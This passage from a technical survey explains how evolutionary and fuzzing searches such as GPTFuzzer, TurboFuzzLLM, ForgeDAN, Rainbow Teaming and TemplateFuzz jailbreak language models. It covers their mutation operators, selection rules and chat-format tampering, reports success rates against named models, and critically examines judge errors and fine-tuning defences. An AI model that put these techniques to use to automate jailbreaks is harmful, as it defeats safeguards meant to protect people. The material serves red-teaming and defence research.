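- **$\beta$, the minimum reward.** If a mutation succeeds at all, its reward can't fall below $\beta$, however long the path.

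In the 2024 paper, Yu and colleagues set $p$ at 0.1, $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 0.2. Suppose a new template works on half of the requests, for a reward of 0.5. If its parent is one of the original templates, the path contains the root and the parent, so the penalty is 0.2 and the reward becomes 0.3. If its parent is three generations further down, the path has five entries and the penalty is 0.5. This would reduce the reward to 0, so the template receives the minimum reward, $\beta$, which is 0.2.

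### Requests that had resisted every human template

Yu and colleagues first tested the 77 original templates without any search. On ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, the best template worked on 99 of 100 requests. On Llama-2-7B, the best worked on 20, 47 templates worked on none, and 46 requests failed with every template.

The strength of a handwritten template also depends on when someone tests it. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, an average of 52 templates worked on each request. On the June version, the average fell to 22, and the ASR of seven templates dropped by more than 90 percentage points.

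The fuzzer then attacked each of the 46 resistant requests separately on Llama-2, using up to 500 queries per request. Yu and colleagues ran this attack with four sets of starting seeds.

| Starting seeds | Requests jailbroken, of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 | 178 |
| The 30 that had worked on some request | 45 | 106 |
| The 5 with the highest ASR | 46 | 22 |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

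The best five seeds had also failed on all 46 requests, but mutations of them succeeded after about 22 queries. When the search started from the templates that had never worked, it needed far more queries and still failed on more than half of the requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that some of those templates contain a usable technique that is too weak as written, or that Meta had specifically trained Llama-2 against them.

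The seed set matters so much partly because this experiment makes little use of the evolutionary search. The run ends at the first success, so if each request starts with a fresh pool, as the description suggests, no new template ever becomes a parent. Every reward stays at zero until the run ends, so the scoring rule can only spread its picks evenly over the original seeds. Each seed gets four or five mutations when 22 queries are spread over five seeds, and just over two when 178 queries are spread over 77. The result therefore shows how often one rewrite of a good handwritten template is enough, but gives little evidence about evolution over many generations.

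### One template for many requests

In the experiment with all 100 requests, Yu and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries to Llama-2, enough to test 500 new templates on every request. They report the top-1 ASR, the share of requests on which the best single template succeeds, and the top-5 ASR, the share on which at least one of the five best templates succeeds. The top-5 ASR therefore allows the attacker up to five attempts per request.

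| Starting seeds | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Human templates, no search | 20% | 47% |
| All 77 templates | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked on some request | 47% | 90% |
| The 5 with the highest ASR | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 53% | 93% |

With this larger budget, the choice of seeds makes much less difference. Starting from templates that had never worked gave a top-1 ASR of 53%, compared with 47% for templates that had worked. The main drawback of poor seeds is therefore that the attacker needs more queries to make up for them.

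Yu and colleagues also started from failed seeds on the two weaker models. Only three of the 77 templates had failed completely on ChatGPT, and from those three the fuzzer produced a template that worked on all 100 requests. Only one template had failed completely on Vicuna-7B. Starting from that one, the search reached a top-1 ASR of about 40% and a top-5 ASR above 65%, well below the human templates' 99% and 100%. Vicuna is the easier target, so the search probably did worse there because it had only one seed.

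In this experiment, the fuzzer picks its best templates using the same requests that the results are based on, which favors templates that happen to suit those requests. The transfer experiment below avoids this by using 100 new requests.

The 2024 paper repeats both experiments on harder requests. Yu and colleagues chose 100 requests on which every human template had failed against both Llama-2-7B and a newer GPT-3.5, and averaged the results over five runs. When the fuzzer attacked the requests one at a time, it succeeded on 90 against Llama-2, with about 345 queries per request, and on about 97 against GPT-3.5, with about 225. The tokens cost around five or six cents per request. When it attacked all the requests together with 50,000 queries, its top-1 ASR against Llama-2 was 58% and its top-5 ASR was 85%. These results were close to those from 2023, even though the human templates' initial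 ASR was now zero.

### Which parts of the search matter

Yu and colleagues tested the seed-selection methods in the 100-request experiment on Llama-2. Each cell gives the top-1 ASR, then the top-5 ASR.

| Seed selection | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% / 55% | 34% / 56% |
| Round-robin | 29% / 59% | 29% / 57% |
| UCB | 55% / 81% | 54% / 82% |
| Standard MCTS | not tested | 50% / 78% |
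| MCTS-Explore | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

Using rewards to choose seeds raises the top-1 ASR by roughly 20 points compared with random choice. MCTS-Explore beats UCB, a much simpler rule, by only four or five points. In the 2024 experiment, the top-1 ASR of the full system had a standard deviation of 3 points over five runs, so its lead over UCB isn't much larger than the variation between runs. Standard MCTS did worse than UCB, which supports the decision to keep older templates available.

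Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer with one kind of mutation at a time in their 2023 paper, and removed one kind while keeping the other four in their 2024 paper. The cells again give the top-1 and top-5 ASR.

| Mutation | Only this kind (2023) | All except this kind (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 37% / 55% | 54% / 82% |
| Crossover | 47% / 72% | 52% / 79% |
| Expand | 39% / 65% | 51% / 80% |
| Shorten | 23% / 49% | 55% / 83% |
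| Rephrase | 32% / 59% | 56% / 84% |
| All five | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

Crossover was the most useful mutation on its own, while shortening alone barely improved on the human templates' 20% and 47%. No single mutation is essential, since removing any one lowers results by at most seven points, and the drop from removing *shorten* or *rephrase* is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Crossover and expansion each produced about a quarter of the generated templates. Yu and colleagues suggest that aligned models may be more vulnerable to longer templates, but say this needs more research.

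In AutoDAN's ablation, rewriting also appeared to be a large source of improvement. In GPTFuzzer, though, how the search chooses what to rewrite matters about as much. Crossover alone with MCTS-Explore reached 47%, while all five mutations with random seed selection reached 37%.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the search

The fuzzer keeps a template if the judge accepts even one reply in 100, so small error rates could have a large effect on the pool. Suppose a template is useless and the target refuses every request. If the judge wrongly accepts each reply with probability 0.0271, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is

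$$1-(1-0.0271)^{100} \approx 0.94.$$

The fuzzer would keep about 94% of useless templates, and the rule for entering the pool would filter out almost nothing.

The effect on the reported ASR would be much smaller. A useless template would get about 2.7 false successes per 100 requests. Among 500 such templates, the luckiest would probably score 8% or 9%, nowhere near 60%. The judge also misses 5.9% of real jailbreaks, so an observed 60% corresponds to a true rate $t$ that satisfies

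$$0.60 = 0.941\,t + 0.0271\,(1-t),$$

which gives 63%. Random errors at this rate would fill the pool with junk and waste queries, but they wouldn't create the headline result.

Junk in the pool can also distort the choice of parents. With the 2024 settings, a template with a single false success gets the minimum reward of 0.2, the same as a template deep in the tree that really works on half of the requests. This seems to have done little harm in practice. Yu and colleagues found that performance stayed fairly stable when they varied the minimum between 0 and 0.5, even though at 0 a template with only a few false successes would have received no reward.

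The judge's errors were probably not independent or evenly spread. The 77 human-written templates produced 96 successes in 7,700 replies from Llama-2, or 1.2%. If the same judge scored those replies, its false-positive rate on them must have been below 2.71%, since that rate would have produced about 200 false successes. Independent errors at that rate would also have left only about five of the 77 templates without any success, but 47 had none. Llama-2 often refuses outright, which is probably easy for a judge to recognize. Partial refusals, in which the model goes along with the template but withholds the forbidden content, are much easier to mistake for jailbreaks.

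This is reassuring about the average error rate but not about the search. If a template reliably leads the model to play a character who talks about crime without saying anything useful, the judge may wrongly accept those replies for many requests. The template then gets a high reward and many offspring, and it may even rank as the best in the run. The arithmetic above can't rule this out, because it assumes that the judge has the same error rate for every template.

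More recent studies confirm that judges' errors are concentrated on certain target models and topics. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which attacks a model by repeatedly sampling replies to altered versions of a request, reports false-positive rates for one judge between 1% and 43%, depending on the target. The highest rate was for a model with a defense called circuit breaking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found an overall false-positive rate of 2.3% for a combination of three evaluators, close to the figure for GPTFuzzer's judge, but 7.6% for requests about chemical threats.

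The effect of the 22% error rate from Chen and colleagues depends on whether ASR is top-1 or top-5. Using their error rates, an observed top-1 ASR of 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 62%, because the false successes and missed jailbreaks nearly cancel out. Top-5 ASR is more sensitive to judge errors because the judge can err on any of five responses to each request. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in five refusals is 13% at a 2.71% error rate and 71% at 22%.

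The single-request experiment is the most vulnerable to judge errors, because the search stops as soon as the judge accepts one reply. If the judge wrongly accepted 2.71% of replies, a false success would come after 37 queries on average, and almost every request would have one within 500. But when the search started from the failed seeds, 25 of the 46 requests went 500 queries without an accepted reply. This implies that the judge wrongly accepted, on average, at most about 0.12% of those replies. An error rate of 0.12% would still be enough to produce all 21 reported successes.

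The judge's original test can't rule out a false-positive rate that low, since the published figures imply that it included only about 995 replies that weren't jailbreaks. The 46 successes from the best seeds are stronger evidence. They took about 22 queries each, so false positives could explain them only if the judge made mistakes far more often.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows the same problem with another judge and another model. It sampled 30,000 replies to each of 400 requests. For the 20 hardest requests, almost all the apparent jailbreaks were false. The judge wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the replies, but even a low error rate can produce mostly false successes when real ones are rare.

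One remedy is to check successes a second time. *PAPILLON* (2024), a later fuzzer, also uses a RoBERTa judge, but passes every reply the judge accepts to GPT-3.5, which checks whether the reply answers the request. This adds little overhead because the slower judge reads only the replies that the faster one accepted. The second check can catch replies that sound criminal but don't answer the question, though it can't recover jailbreaks that RoBERTa missed.

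### Transfer to the commercial models of 2023

To find templates that work on many models, Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together, with a budget of 80,000 queries. The fuzzer tested each new template on all three models with 100 requests and kept it only if it succeeded at least once on every model. This removes templates that exploit a weakness of one model alone. Yu and colleagues then tested the best five on 100 new requests.

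The top-5 ASR was 100% on ChatGPT, about 95% on PaLM 2, over 90% on Claude 2, about 80% on Llama-2-70B (the largest open model in the test), and over 60% on both GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The top-1 ASR, which uses a single template, was lower, but it too was higher than that of the other methods.

The five best handwritten templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG's suffixes. A third comparison method, Masterkey, rewrote the best handwritten template five times without feedback and did about as well as the handwritten templates. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that rewriting alone isn't enough and that the search needs feedback on which rewrites worked.

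The comparison favors GPTFuzzer in some ways. It could query ChatGPT during the search, so its 100% on that model isn't a transfer result. GCG had to prepare its suffixes on open models and had only four suffixes and one combination of them, while GPTFuzzer's five templates were the best of more than 250. Still, GPTFuzzer has a large lead on Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which neither method had queried beforehand.

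In the 2024 experiments, Yu and colleagues used a larger budget of 150,000 queries and again reached a top-5 ASR above 80% on PaLM 2, an early version of Claude, and several open models. Their templates transferred worst to Gemini 1.0, a more recent model, which they suggest Google had tested more thoroughly against jailbreaks. Templates that work across several older models may exploit a weakness that developers have since trained away. Weak transfer doesn't show that Gemini was safe from fuzzing, because a search on Gemini itself might still succeed.

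### Limits of the method

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates often resemble its seeds. Even the *generate* mutation copies the style of an existing template. The search therefore tends to reuse expressions and structures that people have already thought of, and is unlikely to discover a new kind of attack. Yu and colleagues suggest having a language model write the initial templates without human examples.

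The fuzzer also never changes the request. A defender could therefore defeat every template in the pool at once by searching the request for forbidden keywords. Yu and colleagues suggest using a language model to reword the requests too, as another kind of mutation. They are less optimistic about blocking known templates, because a list of them is hard to keep complete and may also block legitimate text.

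The number of queries GPTFuzzer needs is a practical problem for an attacker. In the 50,000-query experiment, Llama-2 received each of 100 harmful requests 500 times, in different templates. A researcher can do this unnoticed with an open model, but a company that sells access to a model sees every prompt, and Yu and colleagues warn that it may block an account that sends too many. They propose saving strong templates for reuse or searching on another model first. Later methods, such as *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), need far fewer queries, and defenders have begun to look for repeated querying.

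## TurboFuzzLLM and later searches: fewer queries and new things to evolve

A team at Amazon Web Services built *TurboFuzzLLM* after finding three problems with GPTFuzzer. GPTFuzzer's mutations covered too narrow a range, its new templates kept succeeding on the same requests while harder ones stayed unsolved, and it tested every template on every request, even when the template was clearly useless. TurboFuzzLLM keeps GPTFuzzer's loop and needs only text access, but it changes how the fuzzer picks templates and mutations and how soon it stops testing a bad template.

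### Choosing templates and mutations

TurboFuzzLLM has ten kinds of mutation, five from GPTFuzzer and five new ones. Two of the new ones are fixed edits that need no mutator model. One discourages the usual forms of refusal, and the other steers the reply toward an affirmative opening. The other three use the mutator model. One adds text to the end of a template, and another rewrites a template using the three best members of its own family as examples. The third, transfer mutation, takes one of the ten best templates so far, compares it with the handwritten template it descends from, and applies the same overall change to a different template. This lets changes that one family accumulated over many rounds reach another family in a single step.

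Where GPTFuzzer picks mutations at random, TurboFuzzLLM learns which ones suit which templates through Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a row for each starting template and a column for each mutation, and all descendants of a starting template share its row. After each round, it updates the score $Q$ of mutation $m$ for family $s$:

$$Q(s,m) \leftarrow 0.6\,Q(s,m) + 0.4\left(r + 0.1\max_{a} Q(s,a)\right)$$

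Here $r$ is the ASR of the new template, and the last term adds a tenth of the best score in the row. Suppose a mutation has a score of 0.20, the best score in its row is 0.30, and the new template works on half of the requests. The new score is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × (0.50 + 0.03), or about 0.33.

The fuzzer either picks a mutation at random, ignoring the scores, or favors mutations with higher scores. The probability of a random pick starts at 100% and falls by a tenth of its current value each round until it reaches a floor of 20%, after about 16 rounds. A similar rule, with one score per template, replaces MCTS-Explore for choosing templates.

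The fuzzer also drops a request as soon as one template works on it. ASR here is therefore the share of requests on which any template in the run succeeded, whereas GPTFuzzer's experiments counted only the best template or the best five.

### Why a short test saves queries

TurboFuzzLLM tries each new template on the requests in random order and abandons the template if too many requests in a row produce no jailbreak. The limit is a tenth of the number of requests, but never below 4 or above 20. With 200 requests, it is 20.

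Suppose the mutator writes 100 templates, of which 90 never work and 10 work on 30% of the requests. Testing all of them on 200 requests takes 20,000 queries. With the early exit, the useless templates use 90 × 20 = 1,800 queries and the good ones use about 10 × 200 = 2,000. The total is about 3,800 queries, roughly 80% fewer.

The risk is that the fuzzer will abandon a template that works on some of the requests it hasn't tried yet. If a template works on a share $p$ of the requests, the chance that its first 20 tries all fail is about $(1-p)^{20}$:

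| Share of requests the template works on | Chance that the first 20 tries all fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

The rule rarely discards a strong template, and discarding a weak one usually matters little. A template that works on 1% of 200 requests would take 200 queries to produce two jailbreaks. But if no other template works on those two requests, the rule has discarded the only one that does.

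To reduce this risk, TurboFuzzLLM can leave a template unchanged and test it on the requests it skipped earlier. This helps only templates already in the pool, because the loop discards any new template that has no successes.

The error probably also grows during a run. The sample is a tenth of the remaining requests, so it shrinks as the fuzzer drops solved ones and reaches its minimum of four when 40 remain. A template that works on 10% of those 40 has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row.

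Short tests also reduce the number of useless templates that enter the pool because of the judge's mistakes. With GPTFuzzer's judge, a useless template's chance of at least one false success falls from 94% in 100 replies to 42% in 20.

### Results against GPTFuzzer

The Amazon team compared the two fuzzers on 200 requests from HarmBench with a budget of 4,000 queries. Both fuzzers used the same mutator model and judge. The team added its general engineering improvements to GPTFuzzer, including the rule that drops solved requests. Each cell gives GPTFuzzer's result, then TurboFuzzLLM's.

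| Target model | ASR | Queries per jailbreak | Templates that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% / 98% | 73.3 / 20.3 | 8 / 38 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 34% / 100% | 60.3 / 14.4 | 7 / 28 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% / 100% | 34.8 / 13.8 | 10 / 26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% / 100% | 3.1 / 2.8 | 8 / 12 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% / 100% | 13.1 / 6.9 | 22 / 30 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% / 100% | 57.1 / 10.2 | 14 / 27 |

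The team reports that TurboFuzzLLM needed about a third as many queries per jailbreak on average. For several models, though, this only reflects the difference in ASR, because queries per jailbreak is the total number of queries divided by the number of requests solved. On GPT-4o, both fuzzers used essentially the whole budget and TurboFuzzLLM solved 3.5 times as many requests, so its queries per jailbreak were about 3.5 times lower. The comparison is cleaner on the two models where both fuzzers reached 100% ASR and stopped early. TurboFuzzLLM used about 9% fewer queries on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47% fewer on Gemma 7B.

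The same judge guided the search and counted the successes, but a rough calculation limits how much its errors could have inflated the ASR. On GPT-4o, the judge accepted 56 of GPTFuzzer's roughly 4,000 replies, or 1.4%. If all 56 were mistakes, and the judge wrongly accepted TurboFuzzLLM's replies at the same rate, about 56 of TurboFuzzLLM's 196 successes would be false and its ASR would still be around 70%. However, the judge could wrongly accept TurboFuzzLLM's replies more often, because the new mutations change how those replies begin.

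The team also tried the templates, without further search, on 100 new requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Depending on the model, 95% to 100% of the requests succeeded with at least one template, and 69% to 91% succeeded with the best single template.

### Which changes helped

The team removed parts of TurboFuzzLLM and attacked GPT-4o again with the same 4,000 queries.

| Version | ASR | Queries per jailbreak |
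|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98% | 20.3 |
| Without transfer mutation | 61% | 32.8 |
| Without the edit that discourages refusals | 69% | 28.8 |
| Without any new mutation | 54% | 37.1 |
| Choosing templates by tree search | 72% | 27.6 |
| Choosing mutations at random | 75% | 26.5 |
| Without early exit | 31% | 65.6 |
| Without warm-up | 93% | 21.4 |
| Without early exit or warm-up | 42% | 47.9 |
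| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73.3 |

Early exit matters most. Without it, the system does hardly better than GPTFuzzer, even with all the new mutations and selection rules. But early exit depends on good candidates, since removing only the new mutations also lowers performance by 44 points.

Oddly, removing only early exit hurts more than removing both early exit and warm-up, the initial stage in which the fuzzer tries the unmodified starting templates. Without early exit, warm-up tests each template on every unsolved request, so 20 ineffective templates are enough to use up 4,000 queries before the fuzzer mutates anything. This probably explains the result, though chance may also play a part.

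More queries can partly make up for a less efficient search. With 20,000 queries, GPTFuzzer's ASR on GPT-4o rose to 69%, still well below what TurboFuzzLLM achieved with a fifth as many queries.

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two fuzzers independently and found much closer results. It ran both on twelve open models, with 100 rounds each and 520 AdvBench requests per template. GPTFuzzer's best single template worked on 69% of requests on average and TurboFuzzLLM's on 68%. For the best five templates, the averages were 89% and 84%. Because both fuzzers got the same number of templates, the comparison doesn't reflect the benefit of abandoning bad templates early, which was TurboFuzzLLM's largest advantage. Shen and colleagues also used a different mutator model to save money, after checking that they could still reproduce the original results.

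They then attacked Llama-2-7B with 50 requests, one at a time, using up to 50 queries per request. TurboFuzzLLM was clearly ahead in this test. TemplateFuzz, in the third row, is their own method.

| Search | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Average queries, successes only | Queries per jailbreak, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 8 | 9.4 | 272 |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 20 | 25.1 | 100 |
| TemplateFuzz | 45 | 9.3 | 15 |

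Shen and colleagues report the first two columns. The last column is calculated by adding 50 queries for each failed request. With failures included, GPTFuzzer needed almost three times as many queries per jailbreak as TurboFuzzLLM. It looks more than twice as efficient by the published average only because it solved the easiest requests quickly and failed on the rest.

### Training a model on the templates

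The Amazon team also used its search results to train a defense. They took 1,171 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Gemma 7B, paired each with a safe response from Gemma, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. When they ran TurboFuzzLLM again on the HarmBench requests, its ASR fell from 100% to 26%, and the queries per jailbreak rose from 6.9 to 75.9. With the old templates on the JailbreakBench requests, the ASR fell from 100% to 35%.

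That 35% is surprisingly high because the test largely reused the training data. Of the training prompts, 971 came from the same JailbreakBench requests and templates, so a model that had fully learned from them would have refused almost everything.

The new search used almost all of its 4,000 queries to reach 26%, and more queries might have raised that figure, as they did for GPTFuzzer on GPT-4o. The team did not report whether the fine-tuned model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

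### ForgeDAN: a new fitness function for AutoDAN

TurboFuzzLLM needs fewer queries, but the judge's verdicts still guide its search. *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes what guides the search. It starts from AutoDAN, whose fitness function measures only the affirmative opening of a response.

ForgeDAN lets the target write a reply and compares it with a reference answer that complies with the request. A text encoder, RoBERTa by default, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The fitness is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing:

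$$f(J) = \cos\big(E(\text{reply}),\,E(\text{reference})\big)$$

Two replies with different wording but the same content therefore get similar scores. Because the method needs only the reply, it, unlike AutoDAN, works with text-only access. Similarity is an imperfect guide, since a vague reply on the right topic may score well without being useful.

ForgeDAN also replaces AutoDAN's refusal list with two trained classifiers. One checks whether the model complied, and the other checks whether the reply is harmful. An attack counts as successful only if both classifiers return yes.

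ForgeDAN mutates templates using eleven kinds of change to characters, words and sentences, and discards any result whose meaning strays too far from the starting template. It doesn't use crossover. The population is only ten templates, the best two of which survive unchanged, and the search runs for at most five rounds, so each request needs at most about 50 replies from the target.

The results, as ASR on AdvBench, were far better than AutoDAN's:

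| Target model | Handwritten DAN template | AutoDAN-HGA | ForgeDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.7% | 11.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 26.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4% | 16.5% | 58.7% |
| TranSpec-13B, a private specialized model | 41.0% | 44.6% | 55.0% |

The AutoDAN figures are suspiciously low. On Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, AutoDAN did worse than the handwritten template, even though it starts from that kind of template and searches for improvements. When Cheng and colleagues reused each evolved template on a different request, AutoDAN's ASR on Qwen2.5 rose from 26.5% to 62.9%. A template should normally do best on the request it was optimized for. Something in the setup seems to have held AutoDAN back, perhaps its rule of stopping at the first reply that contains none of the refusal phrases, so ForgeDAN's lead may be exaggerated.

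The ablation is more informative, because it compares ForgeDAN with versions of itself. When Cheng and colleagues limited mutation to synonym replacement, the ASR stayed between 56% and 98%, and on Qwen2.5 it was slightly higher than with all eleven kinds of mutation. Restoring AutoDAN's fitness function lowered the ASR to 6% on Gemma-2 and 12% on TranSpec. Restoring keyword matching as the judge lowered it from 87.5% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5. The search ends as soon as the judge marks a reply as successful, so keyword matching probably ended most runs on false successes.

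Better rewriting gave one of the largest gains in AutoDAN's ablation, but ForgeDAN's ablation found that even simple rewriting was enough once the fitness function and judge were good.

### Rainbow Teaming: an archive of different prompts

GPTFuzzer's MCTS-Explore is meant to keep one successful family from taking over the pool. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) enforces this more strictly by reserving a place in the population for each kind of attack.

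Rainbow Teaming comes from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation that looks for many good solutions that differ from each other. It keeps a grid, called the archive, with ten risk categories (such as fraud) along one side and ten attack styles (such as role play) along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one complete prompt that includes the harmful request, so unlike the templates above, it has no slot to fill.

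In each round, the search picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell as the destination, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. A mutator model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. The target replies, and a judge model compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. If the new reply is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the current one.

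The judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method because language models agree with people more often when comparing replies than when grading them, and because the search can't tell which prompts are better once they reach the maximum score. Comparing replies requires extra work from the judge. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later method in the same line, criticizes the pairwise comparisons as inefficient and says that keeping only one prompt per cell limits diversity.

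After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 98% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that never moved prompts between cells, did worse on Llama-2. Prompts from one cell therefore seem to be useful starting points for others.

Samvelyan and colleagues discarded rewritten prompts that were too similar to their parents, which removed about 24% of the rewrites. Without this filter, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts in the archive became much more alike, and a standard measure of their overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

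These ASRs aren't comparable with those of the fuzzers, because they are the share of archive prompts that work, and the search can choose any request that fits the category, including easy ones. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search on the 100 fixed requests of JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each, it succeeded on 7 requests according to the benchmark's judge and on 41 according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. With the same mutator model, PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly refines a prompt, succeeded on 1 and 11 requests respectively.

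Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts were, on average, about half as successful on models other than the one the search had attacked. Prompts transferred better from safer models to less safe ones. Those found on Llama-2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, compared with 1% in the other direction.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts as training data, as the Amazon team did, but with a cleaner test. They built 15 archives on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned the model on 12 of them (1,200 prompts paired with refusals) and held back the other three for testing. On the 300 held-back prompts, the ASR fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

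When Samvelyan and colleagues reran the whole search on the fine-tuned model, it reached 39%, far below the original 92%, so the training did help. The held-back prompts had made the model look almost perfect, but they are a static test that the search wrote for the old model, while the new search is adaptive. The researchers expect further rounds of search and training to lower the 39% figure.

### TemplateFuzz: changing the chat format

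The searches described so far change the text of the user's message, whereas Shen and colleagues mutate what surrounds it. Software places each message in a fixed layout, called the chat format, before passing it to a chat model. (Shen and colleagues call this the chat template, but it is unrelated to a jailbreak template.) The format includes a system message, any earlier turns, speaker labels, markers between the parts, and a cue for the model to begin its reply. Developers train the model on one such format, and the model's refusals may depend partly on that format.

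With an open model, the attacker can change any of these parts. TemplateFuzz has one kind of mutation for each of the five parts and starts from the model's normal format. It otherwise works much like GPTFuzzer, but its modified MCTS-Explore adds a format to the tree only if the format beats the average ASR, and prunes branches that stop improving.

A damaged format can also make the model produce nonsense. The search therefore measures how well the model answers 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as well as its ASR on harmful requests. The combined score is

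$$0.2 \times \text{ASR} + 0.8 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

A format with an ASR of 90% and an accuracy of 30% scores 0.42. One with an ASR of 60% and an accuracy of 41% scores about 0.45 and ranks higher. Shen and colleagues included accuracy in the score because an earlier attack, which removed or replaced the whole format, had lowered the models' accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points on Llama-3-8B. With TemplateFuzz's best formats, the six smaller models lost at most 2.75 points.

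Across the twelve open models, the best single format worked on 90.5% of the 520 requests on average, and at least one of the best five worked on 98.2%. Without an attack, eleven of the twelve models complied with fewer than 3%. Shen and colleagues also tested five commercial models. Users can't change the real format of these models, so the attack imitated altered formats inside ordinary messages. At least one of the best five worked on 80% to 100% of the 100 requests tested, depending on the model.

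To make the search fast, they judged replies with a list of phrases, which they refined until it agreed with a slower judge model more than 90% of the time. They then labeled 520 replies by hand and reported an accuracy of 88.3%, a true-positive rate of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 8.0%. These figures can't all be right, because a judge's accuracy must lie between its success rate on real jailbreaks (here 92.7%) and its success rate on other replies (92.0%). If half of the replies were real jailbreaks, as the figures for the original list imply, an accuracy of 88.3% would mean a false-positive rate of about 16%.

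The judge's errors matter little for the best format on Llama-2, which worked on 95.6% of requests, unless they cluster on that format. They matter much more when the search attacks requests one at a time, as with GPTFuzzer. With a false-positive rate of 8%, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is over 98%, and the first would come after about 12 queries on average. TemplateFuzz solved 45 of 50 requests in an average of 9.3 queries, so false positives alone could produce a similar result. Shen and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer solved only 8 of 50 requests, which suggests that ordinary refusals rarely fool the judge, assuming the same judge scored both methods. But altered formats may produce stranger replies that fool it more often, and the hand-labeled sample came from TemplateFuzz's own attacks.

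### Operators, population sizes and repeated runs

Shen and colleagues also tested other selection methods on Llama-2-7B. With 100 rounds and all five kinds of mutation, the best format worked on 74% of requests with random selection, 83% with a genetic algorithm and 96% with their own method. When they used their own method with only one kind of mutation, the best format worked on between 27% and 60%, so random selection with all five kinds did better than their method with any one. For GPTFuzzer, the selection method and the variety of mutations mattered about equally.

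Most of these papers give little evidence about population size. Cheng and colleagues say they chose a population of ten, with two elites, by experiment, but they show no results for other sizes. Their success with such a small population suggests that a good fitness function can make up for few candidates. Rainbow Teaming's 100 places serve a different purpose, because the number depends on the categories the researchers want to cover.

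Dong and colleagues set out how evolutionary-computation researchers compare searches. For a fair comparison, researchers state how they measure search effort (in target queries, for example), the total budget, the stopping rule and the number of independent runs. They can fix the budget and compare success, or fix a level of success and compare the effort needed to reach it. The Amazon team mostly fixed the budget, but also reported that TurboFuzzLLM needed about 8,000 queries to succeed on every HarmBench request against a 2023 version of GPT-4, up from 80% of requests with 4,000 queries.

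Dong and colleagues also recommend summarizing repeated runs with a median and a measure of spread, since two runs of the same random search can end differently. Samvelyan and colleagues report averages and standard errors over three runs. The main comparisons for TurboFuzzLLM, ForgeDAN and TemplateFuzz give a single figure for each setting. That is enough to trust the 67-point drop from removing TurboFuzzLLM's early exit, but not to rank its selection rules, where removing one gave 72%, the other 75%, and both 76%.

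## Readability and cost compared with gradient attacks

People who build template searches usually claim that their prompts read more like ordinary text than those from gradient attacks, which helps them get past a perplexity filter, and that the search costs less. Liu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with GCG on the same AdvBench requests and the same three open models, and AutoDAN did better on both readability and cost. Other experiments suggest, however, that neither advantage comes simply from avoiding gradients.

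### Perplexity

Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each column shows the model that the search attacked.

| Prompt | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN template | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| GCG | 1,532 | 459 | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 46 | 39 | 54 |

AutoDAN's templates are far closer to ordinary text than GCG's prompts, but its search makes the text less natural. The plain genetic algorithm raises perplexity from 23 to about 40, and the word-level search raises it further, by 36% on Llama-2. Swapping a word for a near-synonym can lower the loss while making the sentence slightly odd, and the fitness function doesn't penalize that.

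### Why GCG's suffixes are garbled

GCG's loss doesn't reward readability. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and 50 of them would fit naturally at a given place in the suffix. If the gradient doesn't favor those 50, about one of the 512 swaps that GCG tries at each step is a natural one. GCG keeps that swap only if it has the lowest loss of all 512, and even then a later swap next to it will probably break the phrase.

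AutoDAN uses the same loss as GCG but edits the prompt differently. Its prompts are readable because it starts from prose, and its sentence exchanges, near-synonyms and rewordings usually keep the text readable. Optimizing the same loss with GCG's single-token swaps would produce garbled text.

### A perplexity filter and a paraphraser

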